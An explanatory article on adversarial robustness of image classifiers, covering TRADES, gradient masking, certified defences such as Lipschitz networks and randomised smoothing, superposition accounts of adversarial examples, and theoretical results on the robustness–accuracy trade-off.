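Croce and Hein tested an adversarially trained network with 87.1% clean accuracy and 44.0% robust accuracy, so its natural error was 12.9% and its boundary error was at least 43.1%.

Training can't minimise these error rates directly, because a tiny change in the weights usually changes no classification and so gives gradient descent no direction to follow. TRADES replaces each with a smooth quantity. For natural error it uses cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct label. For boundary error, it uses the fact that an input near the boundary has an allowed perturbation that changes the network's answer. TRADES therefore penalises the largest difference it can find between the prediction for the original image and the prediction for a perturbed one. The usual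 measure of this difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of p·ln(p/q) over the classes, where p and q are the two predicted probabilities. The full objective is

minimise over θ: E[cross-entropy(f(x), y) + β · max over allowed δ of KL(f(x) ‖ f(x+δ))].

Suppose a network gives "dog" a probability of 90% for the original photograph and 60% for the perturbed one, with "cat" as the only alternative. The cross-entropy is 0.11 and the KL divergence is 0.23. With β = 6, the KL term contributes 1.36, so it makes up most of the loss even though both answers are correct.

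Raising β makes the network's output more stable but lowers its clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues measured this for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using a 20-step PGD attack with a perturbation budget of about 8/255.

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

The tradeoff between robust and clean accuracy gets worse as β grows. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18 points and reduced clean accuracy by about 4, while raising it from 3 to 5 increased robust accuracy by 1 point and reduced clean accuracy by about 2. In the extreme case, a network that gives the same output for every image has no boundary error.

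Like ordinary adversarial training, TRADES makes a network rely less on non-robust features, and β controls how strongly. On a larger network, TRADES with β = 6 reached 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.6% robust accuracy, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for the method of Mądry and colleagues under the same kind of attack.

### Gradient masking

A network can also withstand PGD through gradient masking, while still using all its non-robust features. PGD follows the gradient, so it fails if the gradient is zero or points in a useless direction.

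Multiplying all the four-pixel classifier's weights by 100 makes it do this. The score becomes 200 and the loss about 10⁻⁸⁷, which is too small for standard 32-bit arithmetic, so the computed gradient is zero and PGD makes no progress. But the classifier still relies on the texture as much as before, and the perturbation from the worked example would still take its score to −114.

Masking made many defences look stronger than they were. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a major machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on masking. Its attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, within the perturbation limits set by the original papers. The paper found no sign of masking in the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues.

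Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs of gradient masking. A one-step attack may do better than a many-step one, or an attack without access to the network's gradients may do better than one that uses them. An attack allowed to change the image without limit may also sometimes fail, even though it could replace the image entirely. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can show none of these signs and still mask its gradients.

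Changing the training data instead of the training procedure has mostly produced masking. *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?* compared robustified images like those Ilyas and colleagues made with a new dataset, whose images the researchers had optimised directly to make simple models resist attacks. They trained the same small convolutional network on each dataset and tested it against attacks of size 8/255.

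| Training | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, robustified images | 52.9% | 0.0% |
| Standard, optimised images | 67.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 31.5% | 26.2% |

Testing with PGD alone would have made both datasets look much better than adversarial training, because overconfidence had made the networks' gradients vanish, as in the four-pixel example.

Even TRADES sometimes masks gradients. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) reports that some training runs scored much higher against PGD than against AutoAttack, while others with identical settings did not. This gap was more common with small β, small batches and high learning rates.

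Methods that suppress non-robust signals inside the network need the same scrutiny. One earlier method kept only the largest activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, and later turned out to depend on masking. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead use adversarial training and also learn how much to scale activations down. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy against 20-step PGD from 49.1% to 58.7%, but accuracy against AutoAttack rose only from 44.3% to 47.3%. Some of the improvement is real, but PGD overstates the gain by a factor of about three.

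### Limiting how fast the output can change

Masking can make a network look robust in any attack-based test, so some researchers build networks whose robustness they can prove. One approach limits the network's Lipschitz constant L, the most its output can change per unit of change in the input. If the highest class score exceeds the next by a margin M, no perturbation with an l2 length below M/(L·√2) can change the predicted class, though that class may still be wrong. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that computing this certificate requires only one ordinary prediction.

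The Lipschitz constants of successive layers multiply, so designers usually keep each one at or below 1. This means a linear layer may not stretch any input. Training can encourage this with a penalty, or guarantee it by converting unconstrained parameters into weights that meet the limit.

The limit sharply reduces the score of a classifier that relies on fragile features. In the four-pixel example, the weights of the classifier that uses both features have an l2 length of 50.2. Bringing its constant down to 1 means dividing them all by 50.2, which reduces the score from 2.0 to 0.04. The weights of a classifier that uses only the shape have length 4, so dividing them by 4 leaves a score of 0.30. With a single score, the certified radius is the score itself, so a loss that rewards large margins will favour the shape.

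The same thing happens with real images. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, found directions in CIFAR-10 along which the images hardly vary. A robust classifier can't use them, yet a standard network given only those directions still classified the images well.

Lipschitz networks have long done poorly on large datasets. *LipNeXt* (2026) scaled them to about a billion parameters and raised certified accuracy on ImageNet over earlier results, by 8% at an l2 radius of 1 and by 3% at 36/255. The approach is also hard to apply to transformers, the architecture behind many current models. Their attention layers multiply parts of the input by one another, so no fixed constant limits how fast the output can change. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates as large as those of convolutional networks.

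Randomised smoothing can certify any architecture. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the answer can't change within an l2 radius of

R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most common answers and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 90% and 10%, the radius is about 0.64. In practice the probabilities are estimates from a finite sample, so the guarantee holds only with high probability, and each image usually needs several thousand predictions.

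Voting alone does not necessarily change which features matter. Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing a two-class linear classifier leaves all its answers the same. The network learns to rely less on non-robust features when it is also trained on noisy images, as in Prach and Lampert's work. In the four-pixel image, noise with σ = 0.1 is five times as large as the texture's natural variation but only 0.4 times the shape's, so the texture becomes much less useful in training. More noise allows larger certificates but also hides useful detail. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy at a radius of 0.5 with a network that had 67% clean accuracy. At a radius of 3.0, certified accuracy was 12% and clean accuracy was 44%.

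Penalizing the gradient of the loss with respect to the input takes less compute but doesn't itself provide a certificate. For a small l-infinity budget ε, the worst perturbation raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, so reducing that sum should reduce the damage. A network can reduce it by relying less on fragile features, but it can also make the loss flat at the training images while leaving it steep nearby, which is called gradient masking.

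Early penalties on input gradients worked poorly. When Zhang and colleagues tested one on CIFAR-10, it gave 95.3% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) reported results competitive with adversarial training and trained ImageNet models in 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reached 52% robust accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 56% for adversarial training, using 60% of the computation. The method depended on smooth activation functions, which modern vision transformers use. With older, piecewise linear activation functions, the slope can change abruptly close to the image, so a small gradient at the image is weaker evidence that the model is stable on nearby images.

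### Starting from a trained network

Developers can also adversarially fine-tune a network that has already learned its features through standard training. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) do this in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*. They first run adversarial training for one pass through the data and record which weights receive the largest gradients. They then fine-tune about 5% of the weights and freeze the rest.

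The table shows their results for ViT-B, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Weights updated in adversarial fine-tuning | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial fine-tuning | – | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| Full adversarial fine-tuning | 100% | 85.0% | 41.2% |
| Sparse adversarial fine-tuning | 3.6% | 82.6% | 41.6% |

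Accuracy depends heavily on which weights are fine-tuned. When Wang and colleagues chose them by their gradients on unaltered images, clean accuracy was only 54.3%, and accuracy against PGD was 25.4% instead of 44.4%. Sparse fine-tuning saves some memory but no time, because each step still runs the full attack and computes every gradient.

Fine-tuning leaves most of the network unchanged, so it may mainly lower the weight of existing fragile features instead of replacing them. The experiment measured weights and accuracy but not features, so it doesn't show whether this happens. Adversarial pretraining would discourage fragile features while the network first learns, but the developer would have to run the attack throughout pretraining, which is a larger job than fine-tuning.

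### Choosing the norm and the budget

In each of these methods, the developer makes choices in advance that determine which features training discourages, but doesn't need a list of non-robust features.

| Method | Choices in advance |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training, including fine-tuning | Norm, budget, number and size of attack steps |
| TRADES | The same, plus β |
| Robustified dataset | An adversarially trained network, and so its norm and budget |
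| Lipschitz network | Norm, usually l2, and the radius to aim for |
| Randomised smoothing | Type of noise and its strength; Gaussian noise gives an l2 guarantee |
| Input-gradient penalty | How to measure the gradient and how heavily to penalise it |

A budget that is too small leaves some fragile features in use. The dog photograph's texture counts as robust at 1/255, so adversarial training at that budget does little to discourage it. Protection can also end abruptly. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network with a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its accuracy dropped sharply when perturbations slightly exceeded that budget.

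The evidence on other norms is less consistent. The same MNIST network, trained only on l-infinity perturbations, stayed fairly accurate against l2 perturbations with a norm of up to 4.5, some of which could confuse a person. But that test used only PGD, which can miss adversarial examples when a network masks its gradients. Athalye and colleagues, citing earlier work, conclude that l-infinity training gives only limited robustness under other distance measures.

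Robustness to one kind of perturbation may not carry over to another, for geometric reasons. Training with an l-infinity budget of 8/255 limits the change to each pixel, so it never includes large changes concentrated in a few pixels. An l2 guarantee has the opposite weakness, because tiny changes to every pixel add up to a large l2 distance. For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values, a certified l2 radius of 0.5 guarantees protection only against l-infinity changes up to about 0.33/255, far below the usual budget of 4/255. Even a radius of 3.0, at which Cohen and colleagues certified only 12% accuracy, guarantees protection only up to just under 2/255.

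## How does a network store non-robust features, and why does robust training drop them?

The choice of norm and budget determines which features training discourages, but not what happens to them inside the network. Each layer turns an image into a list of activations. Researchers often assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists, so that a furrier image moves the activations further in the "fur" direction. A layer with 512 activations can have at most 512 directions at right angles to one another. If it stores more than 512 features, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition. Several recent papers propose that these overlaps are a cause of adversarial examples.

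### Three features in two dimensions

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2026) gives a small example of three classes in two dimensions. In a version with invented names and numbers, a layer with two activations stores evidence for "dog" along the direction (1, 0), for "cat" along (0, 1) and for "truck" along (0.71, −0.71). To read a feature, the network multiplies each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction and adds the results.

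The dog and cat directions are at right angles, so neither affects the other's reading. The truck direction overlaps with dog by 0.71 and with cat by −0.71. One unit of truck evidence therefore adds 0.71 to the dog reading and subtracts 0.71 from the cat reading. This unwanted effect is called interference.

The network chooses between dog and cat by subtracting the dog reading from the cat reading. An image with 0.3 units of dog evidence and nothing else gives −0.3, so the answer is "dog". Suppose an attacker can change each kind of evidence by 0.1. Lowering the dog evidence and raising the cat evidence brings the difference up to −0.1, so the answer is still "dog". Lowering the truck evidence as well adds 0.14, which makes the difference 0.04 and the answer "cat". If the layer had a third dimension for truck, the attack would have failed.

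The attack depends on the directions of the features as well as on the layer holding more features than it has dimensions. If truck lay along (0.71, 0.71), it would shift the dog and cat readings equally, and the attack would fail even though the layer still held three features in two dimensions.

Real layers hold far more features, usually with smaller overlaps, but the effects add up just as small changes to many pixels do. If 100 features each overlap with a reading by 0.05, changing each by 0.1 can shift the reading by 0.5. Ordinary images activate only a few features at a time, so the interference stays small and the network can learn to ignore it. An attacker can activate many at once, in combinations that ordinary images don't contain.

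### Does superposition make networks vulnerable?

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* tests this in a toy model that compresses 100 features into 20 activations and then tries to recover all 100. The researchers varied how often each feature was zero. When features are rarely active together, overlaps between them do less harm, so the model stores more features. The researchers attacked each model with a perturbation 10% as long as the average input. Models with more features per dimension were generally more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped where models stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

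Changing how often features are active also changes the data, so this isn't a pure test of superposition. The researchers argue that this should, if anything, make the crowded models look more robust, because their inputs have fewer active features.

They also tested the reverse effect by training the toy models on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs, which reduced the number of features per dimension for the same data. In one pair of models they compared closely, adversarial training roughly halved the average overlap. But the adversarially trained models were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the overlaps probably matters here too.

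In real networks, the researchers could not set the amount of superposition directly, so they could test only whether robust training changes it. They fitted sparse autoencoders to the activations of ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet with l2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of candidate features, using only a few at a time. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Less superposition should have this effect, but activations that vary in fewer directions would also be easier to rebuild.

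Stevinson and colleagues studied attacks on a network trained on a synthetic task. Each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the largest total. The network has to pass this evidence through a narrow layer. The researchers used the overlaps between class directions to calculate the best possible perturbation, then compared it with the one PGD found. The cosine similarity between the two was between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means identical directions and about 0 means unrelated ones.

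Crowding greatly reduced robust accuracy in this task, from 92.0% with five classes in five dimensions to 31.0% with six classes in two dimensions. When the layer had one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example that left the correct answer unchanged.

Overlaps could also explain why attacks transfer between networks. When the inputs for different classes were uncorrelated, separately trained networks arranged their directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations in the data forced similar arrangements, 98% transferred.

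The results for real images are less favourable to the theory. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output, then attacked them with l-infinity perturbations of up to 2/255. An attack that changes the prediction from "truck" to "car" also changes the scores of the other eight classes. The last column shows how well the overlaps between class directions predicted these side effects, as a correlation (1 is perfect).

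| Dimensions for ten classes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 0.16 |

In the narrowest layer, overlaps largely determined what the attack did to the other classes. But giving each class its own dimension raised robust accuracy by only about two points. The researchers take this small gain as evidence that these networks aren't vulnerable merely because they lack capacity. It also means that crowding in the last layer explains the form of the attacks much better than why they succeed. Features may still overlap in earlier layers, which this experiment didn't vary. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it's necessary.

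### Robust training doesn't always reduce the number of features

If overlaps cause the vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce superposition everywhere. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it doesn't. They fit a sparse autoencoder to a layer and compute each feature's share p of the total activation. The effective number of features is

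F = exp(−Σ p·ln p),

and dividing F by the number of neurons gives their measure of superposition. Four features with equal shares count as 4. If one feature has 97% of the activation and three have 1% each, they count as about 1.2. In toy models with known features, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the reference values.

The effect of adversarial training depended on how hard the task was for the network. On two-class versions of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, the effective number of features rose by up to 100%. On ten-class versions it fell by up to 60%. Single-layer networks with 8 hidden units lost features on every MNIST task, while those with 512 units gained them even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in late layers grew up to fourfold.

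This might be compatible with the ImageNet result. A thousand classes demand more of a ResNet-18's capacity than ten do, so Bereska and colleagues would expect a reduction there. But the two papers measure superposition differently, one by reconstruction error and the other by how evenly activation is spread. Bereska and colleagues also report patterns they can't explain, such as moderate adversarial training raising the count and stronger training lowering it below the starting point. They recommend using the count only for comparisons, because it depends on how well the autoencoder works.

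A network can have a higher count whether it kept its non-robust features or replaced them with a larger number of robust ones. To find out which features disappear, a researcher has to know in advance which ones are non-robust.

### A test with 70 weak features

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) built data in which it is known which features are robust. The toy model again compresses 100 features into 20 activations and reconstructs them. Elimadi multiplied 30 features by 6.0 and called them robust, and multiplied the other 70 by 0.2 and called them non-robust. At all four levels of sparsity, adversarial training made the model drop exactly those 70, meaning that their directions shrank to almost nothing. Standard training dropped none at the two highest levels.

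The match is exact, but the amplitudes almost guarantee it. When features are zero 90% of the time, about three strong features are active in a typical input, each with a value near 5.7, so the input has a length between 9 and 10. The attack budget is 10% of that, or just under 1. A weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so the attack can be more than four times as large, while an active strong feature is always above 5. Ignoring a weak feature also produces a squared error of at most 0.04, compared with up to 36 for a strong one. A range of intermediate amplitudes would be a much harder test.

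The task is also a poor stand-in for classification, as Elimadi partly acknowledges, because the model reconstructs its input and there are no labels. In classification, a faint pattern can predict the label almost as well as a strong one, as the texture did in the invented dog photograph. Under a reconstruction loss, faintness makes a feature both fragile and unimportant, so the experiment can't show what happens to features that are fragile but important.

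An earlier experiment in the same paper suggests a different cause, which is that crowding alone can make a robust model drop features, even when none is designed to be more fragile than the others. All 100 features in that experiment had the same amplitude and distribution, but adversarial training still dropped more of them than standard training did.

Elimadi also reports that the dropped features had more harmful interference than those the model kept, but this is hard to rely on because the paper's formula for interference contains a mistake. The weights W form a table with 20 rows, one per activation, and 100 columns, one per feature. The overlaps between features are the entries of the 100-by-100 matrix WᵀW. The formula uses WWᵀ, which is 20 by 20 and compares activations, so it can't give a value for each of the 100 features. The text does describe comparing columns, so the mistake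 may be only in the printed formula.

Even with the right matrix, two problems would remain. The paper normalises the weights first, and if that means scaling every feature's vector to length one, the directions of dropped features are mostly noise, because their vectors had almost no length before scaling. The paper also treats a total interference near −1 as a sign that features are stored in opposite pairs, but three directions spaced evenly around a circle also give each feature a total of −1, because each overlaps the other two by −0.5. Neither problem affects the count of 70, which depends only on the lengths.

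### Which features gradient descent learns first

The superposition papers mostly compare trained networks. Two theoretical papers instead track how the weights change during training. Both assume that all features are at right angles to each other, so they explain the vulnerability without superposition.

In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Li and Li (2024) model an image as a set of patches. Each class has a robust feature, which is strong but appears in few patches, and a non-robust feature, which is weak but appears in many. For an elephant, the trunk might be a robust feature and the skin texture a non-robust one. They prove that a two-layer network given standard training on such images learns mainly the non-robust features.

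In one of their simulations, the robust feature has strength 2 and appears in one patch, while the non-robust feature has strength 1 and appears in fifteen. Early in training, a feature's weight grows in proportion to the sum of its cubed strengths over all patches, which is 8 for the robust feature and 15 for the non-robust one. Growth also speeds up as the weight increases, so the gap widens. Once the non-robust feature classifies the training images well, the loss is close to zero and little gradient remains for learning the robust feature.

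Adversarial training begins the same way. In the simulation, the network first reached perfect clean accuracy with zero robust accuracy. The attack budget was 1.2, enough to cancel a feature of strength 1 but not one of strength 2. As the network relied more on the non-robust feature, the attack began to cancel it, and its weight stopped growing. After about 150 passes through the data, the robust feature became dominant.

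The order depends on the assumed numbers. If the robust feature had strength 3, its sum would be 27 and standard training would learn it first. Li and Li looked for the same pattern in real networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, using image sets made by the method of Ilyas and colleagues. Standard training did better on the non-robust set, and adversarial training improved performance on the robust one. But they made the non-robust set with a standard network and the robust set with an adversarially trained one. This weakens the evidence, because each kind of network may simply do well on images made with the same kind of network.

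Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, offer a different account, in which robust training cleans features instead of dropping them. Their inputs combine a small number of active features, k, out of a possible d, and the label depends on a weighted sum of all the features. They prove that standard training gives each useful neuron one main feature plus a faint trace of all the others:

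neuron's weights ≈ main feature + (about k/d) × weighted sum of the other features.

They call this trace a dense mixture. It builds up because each gradient step moves the weights towards directions that correlate with the label on average, and the weighted sum of all features is one such direction. An ordinary input has few active features, so the mixture hardly responds to it and standard training doesn't remove the mixture. A perturbation along the mixture changes all the features at once. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, the mixture responds about √d times as strongly to that perturbation as to an ordinary input of the same length, or 100 times when d is 10,000.

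The theorem holds even with unlimited training data, so overfitting doesn't explain this vulnerability. Adversarial training removes the mixtures and leaves the main features in place. In experiments with AlexNet and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, most neurons' weights pointed in nearly the same direction before and after adversarial training, which fits the theory. But Allen-Zhu and Li start adversarial training from a network already trained in the standard way, which makes small changes more likely than complete relearning.

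### One explanation or two

A non-robust feature is defined by the data and the attack budget, while interference depends on how a network arranges its weights. Each can occur without the other. The classifier that added shape and texture had only two features and no need to overlap them, yet an attack on the texture could reverse its answer. In Stevinson and colleagues' synthetic task, every piece of evidence counted equally towards the correct class, and attacks succeeded only when the network had to overlap its representations of the classes. Stevinson and colleagues point out that the same feature could be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on what it overlaps with.

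Predictive patterns and overlap probably work together in a real network. Images contain a great many faintly predictive patterns, standard training rewards the network for using them, and a layer that stores them all must let them overlap. An attacker can then change robust features too, by pushing many faint ones that overlap with them. But overlap alone doesn't easily explain the fixed-target experiment, in which a new network learned to recognise ordinary photographs from perturbations on wrongly labelled images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* suggests that the perturbations encode combinations of useful features. That may be right, but it relies on predictive patterns again, and the paper doesn't test it.

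The accounts differ most clearly on what robustness should cost in clean accuracy.

| Account | Why clean accuracy would fall | Would a wider network help? |
|---|---|---|
| Non-robust features in the data | The network gives up evidence that no robust feature replaces | Not with this part of the loss |
| Superposition | The network has room for fewer features | Yes |
| Dense mixtures | It need not fall, since the mixtures add almost nothing on clean inputs | Not needed |
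| Weak features learned first | It need not fall, since the robust features are enough | Not needed |

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* calls the trade-off unavoidable if superposition is the main cause, because overlapping features let a network behave like a much larger one. That argument applies to a network of fixed size, but a wide enough network could keep the same features and give each its own dimension. Bereska and colleagues' results suggest that wide networks do add features under adversarial training.

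The two learning theories predict no loss of clean accuracy because they assume that robust features suffice to identify every class. This may not be true of real images. In Allen-Zhu and Li's ResNet-34 experiment, the reported clean accuracy was above 80% for the standard networks and above 65% for the adversarially trained ones. If some of that gap remained no matter how wide the network was or how well training worked, it would have to come from the data.

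## Must a robust classifier be less accurate?

Some of the accuracy loss from adversarial training might be unavoidable. If so, every robust classifier, however large and well trained, would make more mistakes on ordinary inputs than the best non-robust one. Researchers have constructed distributions where this provably happens and others where it provably doesn't, but it is harder to say which kind real images resemble.

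### One strong feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known example. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each normally distributed with mean η·y and variance 1.

Suppose p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d, or 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so the average has the wrong sign only when it falls more than three standard deviations below its mean. A classifier that uses this average is right 99.87% of the time.

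An adversary who can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, can shift the mean of each weak feature from η·y to −η·y. The average of the weak features then has the right sign only 0.13% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't flip its sign.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Strong feature alone | 95% | 95% |
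| Best possible combination for clean inputs | 99.95% | below 1% |

Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can escape this conflict. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy against this adversary is at most

p/(1 − p) · δ.

With p = 0.95, the limit is 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy, the limit on robust accuracy is also 95%, which a classifier using only the strong feature achieves.

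In the proof, the attack leaves 95% of inputs with a strong feature that points to the true class and weak features that point to the other class. These inputs look exactly like clean inputs from the other class whose strong feature is wrong, so a classifier must treat the two alike. Such clean inputs make up 5% of the clean data. To reach 99% clean accuracy, the classifier must follow the weak features on at least 80% of them. It then gets at least 80% of the matching attacked inputs wrong, so it correctly classifies at most 20% of the 95%, or 19% of all inputs.

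This argument doesn't depend on the number of training examples or the type of model, so the loss of accuracy here comes from the data. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, for slightly larger η, a linear classifier with standard training gets more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. With adversarial training, it ignores all the weak features, and its clean and robust accuracy are both p. They saw something similar in a linear classifier that separates handwritten 5s from 7s. Standard training gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels whose correlation was below a threshold set by the allowed perturbation size.

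The theorem covers one family of distributions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, presents the trade-off as a claim that such distributions exist, not as a law for all data. The result requires a strong feature that is sometimes wrong, since with p = 1 that feature alone would be perfect. It also requires a budget large enough to reverse the weak features completely.

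### Gradual reweighting in a Gaussian model

In the previous model, the robust classifier drops the weak features altogether. Ilyas and colleagues analyse a model in which robust training reduces a feature's weight by degrees. Inputs of class y follow a normal distribution with mean y·μ and covariance Σ, a matrix that records how much the features vary, separately and together. The most accurate classifier is

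sign(xᵀΣ⁻¹μ).

When the features are independent, the weight of each is its mean divided by its variance, so a feature that hardly varies within a class gets a large weight. Such a feature is also easy to attack, like the texture in the dog photograph.

Robust training against l2 perturbations learns the correct means but replaces Σ with

Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)·I + √((1/λ)·Σ + ¼Σ²),

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a number that falls as the budget grows. For a tiny budget λ is huge, and the formula gives back Σ. For a larger budget, the middle term adds the same amount of variance in every direction. The classifier then treats its steadiest features as if they were much noisier than they are.

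Suppose two independent features have equal means, and variances of 0.01 and 1. The standard classifier weights them 100 to 1. With λ = 1, the robust classifier learns variances of 1.105 and 2.618, so the ratio falls to about 2.4 to 1. If both means are 0.3, clean accuracy drops from 99.9% to 83.7%, while accuracy against an l2 perturbation of 0.3 rises only from 51% to 59%. The theorem gives λ only up to constant factors, so the perturbation size of 0.3 is a separate choice. This is a large loss of clean accuracy for a small gain in robustness, but different means or variances would change the result a lot.

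Ilyas and colleagues also point out that very similar distributions have no trade-off. On these, standard training learns an accurate but fragile classifier, while adversarial training finds one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. So the presence of useful non-robust features doesn't settle whether a robust classifier must be less accurate. That depends on whether the robust features alone are enough to classify as accurately.

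### Real image classes are far apart

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) argues that a classifier could be both robust and accurate on real images. The paper calls a distribution r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. If r is larger than the attacker's perturbation budget, a perturbed dog photograph can never be identical to a cat photograph, even if the cat photograph is also perturbed. The proof by Tsipras and colleagues depends on this kind of overlap between classes.

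Yang and colleagues measured the smallest l-infinity distance between images of different classes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, they excluded a handful of duplicate or very noisy images.

| Dataset | Usual budget ε | Distance needed, 2ε | Between two training images | Between a test and a training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
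| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

They then prove that any r-separated distribution has a classifier that is always right, even under perturbations of size r. For two classes, say dogs and cats, it takes the sign of

f(x) = (distance from x to the nearest cat − distance from x to the nearest dog) / 2r.

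An unaltered dog photograph is at distance 0 from the nearest dog, which is itself. If the classes are 0.212 apart, as in CIFAR-10, the photograph is at least 0.212 from any cat. After a perturbation of 0.031, it is still within 0.031 of a dog and at least 0.181 from any cat, so the classifier still answers "dog". The guarantee holds for perturbations up to 0.106, more than three times the usual limit. With more than two classes, the classifier picks the nearest one.

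However, "the nearest dog" means the nearest of all dog images that could ever occur, and nobody has all of those images. A classifier that uses only the training images is an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier, which matches this construction only with infinitely many examples. The theorem therefore shows that a suitable classifier exists but doesn't provide a way to learn it.

The separation test is also easy to pass. Under the l-infinity norm, two CIFAR-10 images are far apart if any one of their 3,072 values differs by enough, which is true of almost any two photographs. A larger sample from the same source could also contain closer pairs. Yang and colleagues accept that their measurements don't prove perfect accuracy is possible on the full distribution, but argue that close pairs must be rare, since the test sets contained none. That seems reasonable, and it makes a large unavoidable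 loss of accuracy on these datasets unlikely.

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) reach the same conclusion from human vision in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*. Researchers choose perturbations that people can't notice, so a person is a classifier that is both accurate and robust. But Tsipras and colleagues had already pointed out that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle features that people ignore. Human vision shows that a robust classifier can reach human accuracy, but not that it can match the best standard network.

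### Learning a robust classifier can take far more data

A perfectly robust classifier may exist even when no learning method can find it from a realistic number of examples. Prach and Lampert prove this in their "No Free Robustness" theorem. For any number of training examples, they construct a family of tasks in which an accurate classifier is easy to learn and a perfectly robust one exists, but every learning algorithm has an average robust accuracy below 51%.

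Each input in these tasks has d = ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 7 features. All but the last are large and equal to +1 or −1 at random. A hidden rule, picked at random from all possible rules, assigns a label to every combination of these large features. The last feature is the label multiplied by a tiny number.

The sign of the last feature always gives the label, so a linear classifier can label every clean input correctly. An attacker can set that feature to zero with a tiny change, and the classifier must then rely on the hidden rule. Anyone who knew the rule could still find the label by applying it to the signs of the large features. But the rule is random, so knowing the label for one combination of signs doesn't help predict the label for another. A learner can only guess the labels for combinations it hasn't seen.

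With 50,000 training examples, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, d is 23. The large features have 2²² (about 4.2 million) combinations, and the training set covers at most 1.2% of them, so no learner can have an average robust accuracy above 50.6%. A learner that ignored the fragile feature in order to be robust would also lose almost half its clean accuracy, even though a classifier with no trade-off exists.

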